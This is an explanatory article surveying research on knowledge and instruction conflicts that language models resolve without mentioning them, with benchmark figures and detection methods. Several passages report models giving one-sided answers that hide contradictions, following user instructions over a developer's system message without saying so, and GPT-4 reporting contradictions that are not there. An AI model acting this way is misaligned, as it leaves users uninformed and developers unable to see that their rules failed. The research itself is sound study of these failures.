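# Detecting Conflicts That a Language Model's Final Answer Does Not Mention

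## How a conflict can be registered, settled and left unmentioned

A language model's answer can draw on documents in the prompt, facts learned in training, and instructions from a developer or user. When these sources contradict each other, the model can still produce one fluent answer that shows no sign of the contradiction. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, and whether anyone can recover the contradiction afterwards from the text or from the computation behind it. "Conflict" here means only that incompatible answers or instructions compete in a measurable way, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

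Suppose a user supplies two documents about a bridge and asks what year it opened. Document A gives 1931 and Document B gives 1934. When the model reaches the year in its answer, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to 1931, 0.40 to 1934 and 0.05 to everything else combined. The user sees only "The bridge opened in 1931."

### From documents to a probability

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Real models often split a year into several tokens; the example treats each year as one.) The model turns every token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how these models compute, describes each layer as taking its input from this stream and adding its output back. *A Geometric Perspective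 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention moves information between positions, which is how a date in Document A can affect the position where the answer forms. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. All the numbers the layers compute are activations; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls them "representations".

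After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix and gets one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 are for $T=1$, where the two logits differ by only about 0.32. Over many runs, 55% of the answers would give 1931 and 40% would give 1934. At $T=0.5$ the share of 1931 rises to about 65%, and 1934 falls to just over a third. As $T$ approaches zero, the share of 1931 approaches 100%, so the answers no longer show that the two logits were close.

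The residual stream holds hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position, but the user receives only one token. The stream could therefore carry information about 1934 that never appears in the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and whether an outside observer can recover that information.

Many of those experiments build a detector that gives each prompt a score, which should be higher when a conflict is present. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random prompt with a conflict above a random prompt without one. Suppose three prompts with contradictory documents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two prompts with agreeing documents score 0.5 and 0.2. The prompt with the conflict scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector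 gives 1.0.

### What can conflict with what

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts conflicts over facts by where the competing answers come from. The bridge example is an inter-context conflict because both dates are in the prompt. *ConflictScore* (2026) gives a working test for this kind of conflict, in which a claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One of its examples is the founding year of the University of Warsaw, where genuine evidence gives 1816 and other passages give other years.

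Some apparent disagreements are not real conflicts, which complicates the test. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where two documents describe different things under one name, and cases where two answers differ only in how specific they are. If two documents describe different bridges with the same name, for example, a good answer covers both instead of choosing one.

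A context-memory conflict arises when the prompt contradicts the model's parametric memory, which is what the model can answer from its trained weights without a document. For example, the user might supply only Document B when the model had learned 1931 from its training data. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts mainly to changes in the world after training ends and to misinformation in the documents.

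This kind of conflict can occur only if the model already had an answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as London being the capital of Poland, and then asked for the fact. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true author, but several of them could not name any of the authors even without the false statement, so they had no remembered answer for it to conflict with. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) guard against this in their controlled tests by asking each question twice without documents, once as an open question and once as multiple choice, and keeping only the questions on which the two answers match.

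An intra-memory conflict is entirely within the model's weights, which support incompatible answers to the same question. It shows up when a model answers 1931 to one phrasing of the question and 1934 to another. Xu and colleagues attribute it largely to inconsistent training data. It is the hardest kind to create on purpose, because the experimenter can't just write the second answer into the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts very few studies of it.

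Almost all of this research uses artificially constructed conflicts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group compared such datasets with text retrieved for real claims and found that knowledge conflicts were rare in the real text. Rates from constructed tests therefore describe how a model behaves when a conflict is present, but not how often a user should expect one.

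Instruction conflicts, in which two instructions in the prompt cannot both be satisfied, are different because no archive can settle them. Sometimes one instruction outranks the other, as when a developer's rule overrides a user's request, and then there is a right choice. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts without a ranking. It assigns a model two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, in the same standing instructions, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them.

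### Representing, settling, disclosing, being wrong

When Documents A and B disagree, four possible events are easy to confuse. The model may represent the disagreement, meaning that its activations differ systematically according to whether the documents agree. It may give an answer that follows one document over the other. It may disclose the disagreement in its answer. Finally, its answer may be wrong. A silent resolution occurs when the answer follows one document and the model does not disclose the conflict.

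Each event can happen alone. Let 1931 be the true year.

If the user asks who designed the bridge, and the documents agree on that, the model's activations may still represent the conflict over dates. The answer contains no date, so the model has nothing to settle, disclose or get wrong. If the model instead copies the first date in the prompt, it follows Document A and gets the year right without comparing the documents. A model that answers every history question with "sources vary on the exact year" and gives no year discloses a real disagreement by luck, without comparing the documents or choosing between them. A model that garbles the digits, also without comparing the documents, may answer 1913, which is wrong and matches neither document.

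In the original example, the answer that doesn't mention the conflict is correct. If the bridge had opened in 1934, the same computation would have produced an error. Testing a model's accuracy therefore can't replace testing whether it discloses conflicts.

Assefa and Cho (2026) designed the experiments in *Hidden Commitment* around these distinctions. They gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small open model, questions with two incompatible documents, and labelled each answer by the document it followed, whether or not that document was true. In one item, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. They told the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but it gave 1989 without mentioning the other date. Over 1,500 questions with a similar instruction, 35.3% of the answers disclosed the conflict. This counts 181 answers that broke off early as non-disclosing;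 without them the rate is about 40%. Of the 529 answers that disclosed the conflict, 193 still leaned towards one document. These rates are probably weak evidence about larger models.

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap with instructions in five small and mid-sized models. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. While doing a task under both roles, they stated the incompatibility in 22% of answers and mentioned some looser tension in another 36%. The 72% shows what the models can work out when asked. They may not compare the roles during the task, so the gap doesn't establish that they registered the conflict each time and left it unmentioned.

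Activations give more direct evidence of what information was present in the model during the task. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish contradictory evidence from consistent evidence. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers. The same model correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions involving misinformation and 19.5% of those where the evidence came from different dates. So a model's activations can contain information about a conflict even when many of its answers are wrong. This doesn't show that the model used the information, because a classifier can detect a difference that has no effect on later layers.

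Sun and colleagues apply the same separation to agents, systems in which a model searches the web or runs code over many steps. They score whether the agent recognises a conflict in its intermediate steps, whether it takes a new action in response, whether the final answer states any remaining uncertainty, and whether that answer is correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 90% on recognition in a benchmark of difficult web searches (the score, F1, also penalises false alarms), but its wrong final answers often stated no uncertainty. The disclosure score covers only wrong answers, so it excludes correct answers that disclose nothing, like the one about the bridge.

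### Conflict without uncertainty, and the reverse

The figures 0.55 and 0.40 suggest a conflict between sources but don't establish one. A single document that read "opened in 1931 or 1934; the register is illegible" could produce the same pair, because it would leave the model uncertain without any competing source.

Evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for combining imperfect sources, precisely distinguishes conflict from imprecision and ignorance. It lets a source put weight on a set of answers as well as on a single one. *InfoGatherer* (2026) uses "imprecision" for weight on a limited set, such as {1931, 1934}, and "ignorance" for weight on the set of all possible answers. Conflict arises only when sources put weight on answers that exclude each other.

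Suppose Document A assigns a weight of 0.9 to 1931 and 0.1 to "any year", and Document B does the same for 1934. The conflict $K$ is the product of the incompatible weights, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The standard rule for combining the two sources discards the conflicting weight and rescales the rest by $1/(1-K)$, which gives about 0.47 for each year and 0.05 for "any year". The illegible register, split evenly, gives 0.50 for each year, with $K = 0$. These numbers are nearly the same, so someone who sees only them cannot recover $K$. No one has shown that language models run this calculation, but it explains why a probability over answers need not show where the doubt came from.

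There is some evidence that models distinguish internally between sources of doubt. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) treat conflicting evidence as one form of uncertainty, alongside ambiguity, missing information and general doubt. In a check they present as preliminary, they compared activations on pairs of prompts that differ in only one of these respects, then mapped the differences to words. The differences for conflicting evidence mapped to words like "controversial" and "contentious", and those for missing information to "cannot" and "unable".

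A model can also be highly confident when its documents conflict. If Document B were an anonymous forum post, the model might give 1931 a probability of 0.97, even though the documents would contradict each other as much as before. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) reports something close to this in six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Adding a correct document before a lone misleading one introduced a contradiction, yet four of the six models became more certain on average. Adding a misleading document after a lone correct one reduced the average margin between the two answers in every model. Han and colleagues suggest that certainty often depends on which document comes to dominate the answer. A detector that flags only low confidence would therefore miss conflicts in which one document strongly dominates.

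### Who would want to know, and where they could look

Someone relying on the bridge answer would probably check an archive if they knew the documents disagreed. Assefa and Cho make the same point about medical, legal and civic uses, where it matters whether an answer rests on settled evidence or on one contested source. Sun and colleagues note that people typically inspect only the final answer of a long agent run. This makes the problem worse, because they can't act on a doubt that the agent dropped partway through.

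An overseer also needs alarms that are correct often enough to be worth reading, which is harder when conflicts are rare, as Augenstein reports they are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of conflicts and raises a false alarm on 10% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a hundred contains a conflict, 10,000 prompts yield 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. AUROC does not reflect this imbalance because it does not depend on how common conflicts are.

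Researchers can look for a conflict in four places, which require increasing access to the model. Reading the answer and any reasoning the system displays requires only the text. Comparing repeated samples requires running one prompt many times at a temperature above zero. It often also requires a second model to group the answers by meaning, as in a measure called semantic entropy. Token probabilities require a provider that returns them, and a method called the logit lens, which takes a similar reading from earlier layers, requires access to the model's internals. Activations, which researchers often read with small trained classifiers called probes, require either the weights or a developer willing to record the activations.

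Output-side information is everything available without activations, including the prompt. In the bridge example, the answer's wording does not reveal the conflict. Ten samples at $T=1$ would include 1934 at least once with a probability above 99%, and the token probabilities would show it in a single run. Neither would distinguish two conflicting documents from one illegible register. But an overseer who has the prompt can read both documents or have another model compare them, so methods that use activations have to improve on a fairly strong baseline. That baseline is weaker when one side of the conflict is in the weights, because there is no second document to read.

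## What models answer when documents and memory disagree

Researchers find out which source a model follows by asking it the same question twice, first without a document (the closed-book condition) and then with a document that contradicts its first answer (the open-book condition). *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in detail. One of its questions is which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873.

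Asked which disease Tesla contracted, the model answers malaria when it has no document, but the true answer is cholera. Kortukov and colleagues keep only questions that the model gets wrong, because their documents are accurate and a correct answer would not conflict with them. They also drop questions where a second model finds that the document supports the "wrong" answer. This can happen when the answer is vague, such as "an infection". They then ask the remaining questions again with the document, in this case a biographical passage in which Tesla returns to his birthplace, contracts cholera and spends nine months in bed. They count "cholera" as following the document and "malaria" as keeping the memory, while "typhoid" would match neither.

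An answer that mentioned both diseases and pointed out the disagreement would have no category of its own. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) switched to multiple choice because one answer can contain both candidates. The options were the memory answer, the document's answer and "Uncertain". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) counts hedged answers as matching neither source. These experiments therefore measure which side a model takes, but not whether it discloses the conflict.

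### Swapped names, invented passages and real documents

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. If $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original name and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute, their memorization ratio is

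$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If 20 out of 100 answers are Germany, 50 are Taiwan and 30 are something else, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29. It excludes the other 30 answers, including any hedged ones.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model on general-knowledge questions and another on news questions. The first gave the original name up to 20% of the time, and the second did so up to 75% of the time. The researchers concluded that models rely too much on memory.

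Xie and colleagues suspected that the editing caused this. If a passage is changed to call London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, the rest of the text supports the original answer. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch to support false answers. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace. The eight models they tested mostly followed such passages. When GPT-4 was given two of them and none supporting its memory, it gave the memory answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers. With one passage supporting each answer, the figure rose to 65.4%, and even with two passages contradicting its memory and one supporting it, the figure was 50.3%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

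Kortukov and colleagues found that, with real documents, three open models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. This probably understates how often the models relied on memory, because an answer counted as kept only if it matched the earlier one exactly. A reworded version would have counted as a failed update, as about a fifth of the answers did. The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared somewhere in the passage, as it would if the Tesla biography also mentioned a malaria outbreak.

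The studies differ in the memories they contradict as well as in how real their documents look, so their results don't show that models will follow any document that looks real. Longpre and colleagues put false information against answers that were true, whereas Kortukov and colleagues put true information against answers that were false. A model that wrongly answers that Tesla had malaria may have learned very little about his illness, and a weak memory is easy to override. Jeripity Venkata's results give this some support. Llama 4 Maverick followed a contradicting statement on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without a document, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models in that study showed no significant difference, so weak memory can't be the whole explanation.

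Longpre and colleagues also didn't ask the model the questions without the passage. They selected questions that the model answered correctly with the unedited passage, which doesn't establish that it could have answered them from memory.

As for coherence, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 of their models, by a median of 0.19, as Xie and colleagues would predict. But in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, adding unrelated text about plant cells after the false sentence raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same unrelated text often had the opposite effect in newer model families. Some of the effect of a coherent passage may therefore come from its extra length.

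### The task and the wording

Most earlier results come from tasks in which the model is supposed to answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the facts constant and changed the task. For each of six models, they collected answers that the model gave when asked in several ways, and for which it also rejected the alternative. They then paired each answer with three kinds of passage: one that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

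When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference. When the models had to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. When it had to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones because its memory interfered. A single rate of "following the document" would describe the model badly, since it relied too much on the passage in one task and too much on its memory in the other.

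Jeripity Venkata tries to fit the older results into one framework with three situations. If a model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, its response should depend on the document's quality. If the model has already committed to an answer, its response should depend on how well it knows the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, they should determine the response.

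He tested five models on up to 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a given film. The contradicting document was a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" for a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The percentages below show how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False statement alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
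|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

For the middle column, the model's closed-book answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier reply, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. Claude gave the false answer on 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, but on 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. For GPT-5.5, the form of the conversation also affected the answer. When the user only told it what it had said before, in the same message, it gave the false answer 98% of the time, as if it had given no earlier answer.

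Some of the high figures may not involve a conflict, because Jeripity Venkata kept questions that the models couldn't answer correctly on their own. Without a document, GPT-5.5 got only 62% right and DeepSeek V3 only 40%. But a single false sentence usually did override GPT-5.5's memory when that memory was correct. When the user reminded it of a correct answer it had given without the document, it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

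The last column shows the largest effect for most models, and Jeripity Venkata calls the task instruction the most powerful variable in the study. When he told the models to use only the document, they gave the false answer almost every time. But the own-knowledge prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the two instructions differed in more than which source to use. DeepSeek V3 is an exception, because its own earlier answer reduced document-following more than the instruction did. About a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither source, so part of the drop wasn't a return to memory. He acknowledges that the claim about document quality rests on comparing older papers, because he didn't vary the quality himself.

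The warning may also help explain why GPT-5.5 resisted the document so well under this instruction, while GPT-5.2 did not in the experiments by Sun, Bai and Dredze. The plausible passages in those experiments were also harder to dismiss than a one-sentence claim, because they came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that several other factors affect how often a model gives the memory answer, though few do so reliably. Larger models gave it more often, partly because they had learned more facts. Models also tended to keep facts about frequently mentioned countries, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised the rate of memory answers by 21 percentage points in one version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13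 in Qwen3. The wording of the question had the largest effect. In Qwen3-14B, the rate differed by up to 95 points between an ordinary question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of". *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that the type of fact matters too, with documents overriding stable facts more easily than changing or disputed ones.

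### Two documents that contradict each other

When the prompt contains both sides of a disagreement, the model could compare them and report the conflict. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on 1,500 such prompts. Each prompt combined a passage that answered a question with a version that a language model had altered to support a different answer. In one item, the passages disagree about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The prompt told the model to answer "conflict" if it found conflicting information or several answers. Performance varied greatly between model families, and Microsoft's Phi-3 models did especially badly.

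This tests disclosure under favourable conditions, because the prompt describes the problem and includes the word for it. It also can't measure false alarms, because all 1,500 prompts contain a contradiction. A model that always answered "conflict" would get a perfect score.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers used passages that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as inconsistent to build 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. In one pair, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. Other contradictions take arithmetic to detect. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, which implies 764 survivors.

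On 48 of these questions, human graders checked whether five models gave both answers, indicated that they contradict each other and favoured neither. The models met this standard in 2.1% to 10.4% of their answers when simply told to answer from the context, and in 10.4% to 43.8% when told to take conflicting information into account. Llama-3-70B improved the most, from 10.4% to 43.8%, while GPT-4 only rose from 6.3% to 10.4%. Most of Llama's gain came from obvious contradictions, where it reached 60.0%, compared with 17.6% on contradictions that required reasoning.

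These figures understate how often the models told the user about the disagreement, because the graders marked an answer only partly correct if it gave both numbers of monks and then argued for one of them. Mistral-7B often gave such answers. Hou and colleagues report that the models typically relied on one passage and disregarded the other, so silent resolution was still the usual outcome, but they don't give a separate rate for it.

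The same models did much better when asked to look for a contradiction. GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of them. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 confirmed that there was no contradiction in only 44% of cases and invented one in the rest, which makes its reports hard to rely on. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's top ten results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous questions. If a quarter of document pairs conflicted and GPT-4 performed as it did above, only about a third of the contradictions it reported would be real.

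The 25% figure looks inconsistent with Augenstein's finding that conflicts are rare in real text, though a difference in definition may partly explain this. Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever two search results, read separately, suggest different answers, even if the texts don't strictly contradict each other. An expert who checked 50 questions also agreed only moderately with the original labels.

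Newer models still do poorly on harder versions of this task. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial shortcomings in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on long web pages that contradict each other. Sun, Bai and Dredze also gave their models two contradictory passages and expected both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible, slightly below a much smaller open model, OLMo2-13B. The score, F1, normally gives partial credit for one of two correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model disclosed the conflict. None of these results shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 do so.

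Using a language model to grade the answers adds another source of error. Hou and colleagues' automatic grader, Llama-3-70B, marked 39.6% of Mistral-7B's answers correct, while human graders accepted 20.8%. The scores differed because Llama-3-70B gave full credit to answers that mentioned both sides and then rejected one. A grader can also have the same conflict between document and memory as the model it grades. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that GPT-4o sometimes marked answers wrong because they contradicted its own knowledge, even though they matched the document.

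### What a one-sided answer leaves open

If a model answers "malaria" without a document and "cholera" with one that says cholera, the document influenced the answer. Sampling doesn't explain the change if the temperature is zero, as it was in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. Unrelated text probably wouldn't have had the same effect, because a passage about plant cells might change the answer but wouldn't supply the word "cholera". A change from malaria to typhoid is weaker evidence, because the added text affected the answer but its content may not have mattered.

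An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the passage, or it may have processed both diseases and favoured malaria. Longpre and colleagues have some evidence on this from comparing the model's confidence before and after they swapped the names. Even when the model kept the original name, it was less confident with the edited passage in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the question set. If the edit had made no difference, the figure should have been around 50%. So the passage often affected the computation without changing the answer.

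That still doesn't show that the model represented the competing name. Confidence could have fallen because the edited passage no longer supported Germany, whether or not Taiwan was a serious candidate. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would need a third passage with the name deleted and not replaced.

The same uncertainty arises when a model gives the document's answer. Claude gave the false answer almost every time when Jeripity Venkata told it to use only the document, and 8% of the time when he told it to use its own knowledge, although the document contained the same sentence both times. Claude could clearly still retrieve the remembered answers with that sentence present, but the second instruction may have caused it to retrieve answers that it never retrieved under the first. Similarly, GPT-4 succeeded at finding contradictions when asked, but the request may have prompted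 a comparison that the model doesn't make when it answers ordinary questions.

Quite different computations can therefore produce the same one-sided answer. A model that answers "cholera" might have copied the first suitable name it found, or it might have carried both candidates through most of its layers and settled on one near the end. Yang and colleagues' classifiers could tell contradictory from consistent evidence by the activations alone, which suggests that information about the side missing from the answer is often present. Assefa and Cho investigate whether that information affects the answer by changing the activations.

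## What models answer when instructions disagree

A user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and, later in the same message, says it must contain at least ten. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave such a request to two models. GPT-4o wrote the email without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed it out and asked which version the user wanted.

Both lengths came from the same user, so only the user can choose between them. If the five-sentence limit had come from the company that runs the email tool, there would be a right choice, and the company might not want the model to discuss such limits with customers. Whether a model is wrong to resolve a conflict silently therefore depends partly on whether one instruction outranks the other.

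### When one instruction outranks the other

Chat systems keep the developer's standing instructions, called the system message, separate from what the user types. *IHEval*, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation, and text from tools such as a web reader.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should follow the higher-priority instruction and ignore the lower one. A translation bot that receives some other request may say that it only translates. But asking the user to clarify gives the user's instruction the same standing as the developer's, and following both instructions could lead a shop's bot to discuss a competitor's products. Their scoring makes some allowance for a short explanation but penalises asking for clarification or following both instructions. On this view, a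 model that rarely discloses conflicts is not necessarily failing, although a user whose request it ignored might still want to know why.

A model's failure to mention a conflict is harder to defend when it follows the lower-ranked instruction, because the developer has no sign that the rule failed. The 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested often followed the lower-ranked instruction. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.0 out of 100 when the messages agreed to 70.0 when they conflicted. Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 85.1 to 30.7, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 78.8 to 14.0.

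*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with simpler rules. It tested six models with one formatting rule in the system message and the opposite rule in the user's message, such as all capitals against all lowercase. The models followed a rule given alone 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of answers, depending on the model.

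The models also rarely mentioned the conflict, with rates ranging from 0.1% of answers for Qwen2.5-7B to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Mentioning it did not ensure that a model followed the system message's rule. When Llama-3.1-70B mentioned a conflict, it followed the user's rule slightly more often than the system message's. When GPT-4o mentioned one, it almost never followed the user's rule, but about half of those answers satisfied neither rule.

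These models are from 2024, but newer models that mention conflicts more often don't necessarily follow the system message more often either. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of its answers, while most models did so in 0.3% to 6.3%. However, it followed each side about equally often. Gemma-4-31B commented in only 4.1% of answers and favoured the system message much more strongly.

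### Which cues decide the winner

The official ranking often fails to decide which instruction a model follows, so other features of the prompt must do so, including how strictly each instruction is worded. In one *IHEval* task, the system message contains an instruction to translate a maths problem into Spanish, and the user's message contains an instruction to solve it. When both instructions were mildly worded, the average translation score was 28.3. It rose to 50.6 when the system message prohibited any other output, and fell to 10.4 when the user's message did so instead.

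Models may also handle a conflict better when the user explicitly challenges the system message's rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which covers 32 model configurations, reports results consistent with this. When an ordinary-looking request would break the rule, the model first has to recognize the conflict.

Models are also biased towards some rules over others. Geng and colleagues measured this by putting both conflicting rules in the user's message with no ranking. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals and ten or more sentences over fewer than five. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B favouring short texts and Llama-3.1-8B long ones. A model can therefore appear to obey the system message when it would have written that way anyway, so they tested every pair of rules in both arrangements, swapping which rule was in the system message.

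Telling the model how instructions are ranked helps only in some forms. Zhang and colleagues added a general statement that system messages come first, and saw no noticeable improvement in three models. Geng and colleagues labelled the two conflicting rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and said which to follow, which a developer can do only for conflicts someone has foreseen. Llama-3.1-70B then obeyed the preferred rule up to 79.7% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the rule was only placed in the system message.

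A system message comes before the user's message, the software marks it with a different role, and it usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these features by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open models, most of them with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 configurations. In a typical task, up to five sources each require a different naming style for the same data field, and a program checks which style the reply uses.

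The order of the two conflicting lines had a large effect. When both were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did.

*ConInstruct* found the reverse within a single message, where the later constraint was more likely to win. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. The instructions in *ConInstruct* average 139 words and ask for pieces of writing, while most of those in *Position, Role or Label?* are one line long and concern tools, files or formats. Both studies show that order matters, but they don't provide a way to predict which instruction will win in a new prompt.

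For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's policy first, either as a real system message or as user text labeled "Operator policy". Surprisingly, models followed the policy less often in all 26 configurations when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the software puts the tool descriptions beside the system message, so the policy's position relative to them changed too. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the researchers found no clear drop in any configuration.

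Training probably affects which instruction a model follows. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank these sources. When the operator's policy came first, the two gpt-oss versions followed it in 63% and 76% of the decided conflicts, while the Qwen 3 models followed it in only 6% to 17%. The two families also differ in other ways, such as prompt format.

At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. This figure could be too low, because Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords and excluded replies that took no action, such as those that only asked which instruction to follow. In one reply that flagged a conflict, Qwen3.5-27B listed five incompatible instructions and then chose the user's as the "most immediate and explicit".

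### Answers that mix both instructions

Some answers follow parts of both instructions, which can make the conflict hard to see. In one *IHEval* task, the system message calls for a list of the verbs in a passage, and the user's message calls for a Spanish translation. Claude 3 Sonnet replied with a list of the verbs in Spanish. In another task, the system message requires at least five sections with their names between asterisks, and the user's message allows no more than three, with their names in square brackets. Some answers had five sections with names in square brackets.

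Both answers look finished, so a reader would have to compare each one with both instructions to find the fault, and users usually can't see the system message. In *IHEval*'s language tasks, such partial mixtures made up about 10% of the errors. In another 9%, the model carried out both instructions in full, and in 61% it followed only the lower-ranked one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model produces these mixtures because it misreads the instructions as compatible. If so, both instructions influenced the answer, but the model detected no conflict to disclose.

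The scoring can also hide answers that mix the two instructions. Geng and colleagues count an answer that is partly English and partly French as following neither instruction, the same as an answer that ignored both. The share of answers that follow one instruction therefore doesn't show how much the other influenced the rest.

### Two roles with equal authority

When no instruction outranks the other, there is no correct winner, and a silent resolution makes a choice that nobody authorised. *Silent Arbitration*, by Lee and colleagues, is the most direct test of this situation. Its eight pairs of opposing roles are:

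- a helpful assistant and a cautious one
- a quantitative analyst and a plain-speaking explainer
- a buyer and a seller
- a supportive ally and a critic
- a risk-taker and a risk-avoider
- a conservative and a progressive
- a Kantian, who judges acts by duty, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences
- an introvert and an extravert

Lee and colleagues wrote 20 task questions for each pair, ten designed to favour each side. They gave the questions to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every question three times under each of three ways of combining the roles, with the roles in both orders, for a planned total of 14,400 answers. They also asked each model one question per pair directly about whether the two roles were compatible.

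Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judged the answers. By its count, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of the direct checks but stated one in only 22% of their task answers. In 42% of the task answers, they mentioned no tension at all.

In 45% of the answers, one role dominated. Another 30% blended the roles into a single compromise, and 23% answered from each role in turn. The models refused in the remaining 2%. Across all the pairs, each side dominated about equally often, but within some pairs the models strongly favored one side. In the buyer-seller pair, the buyer dominated 48% of the answers and the seller only 14%.

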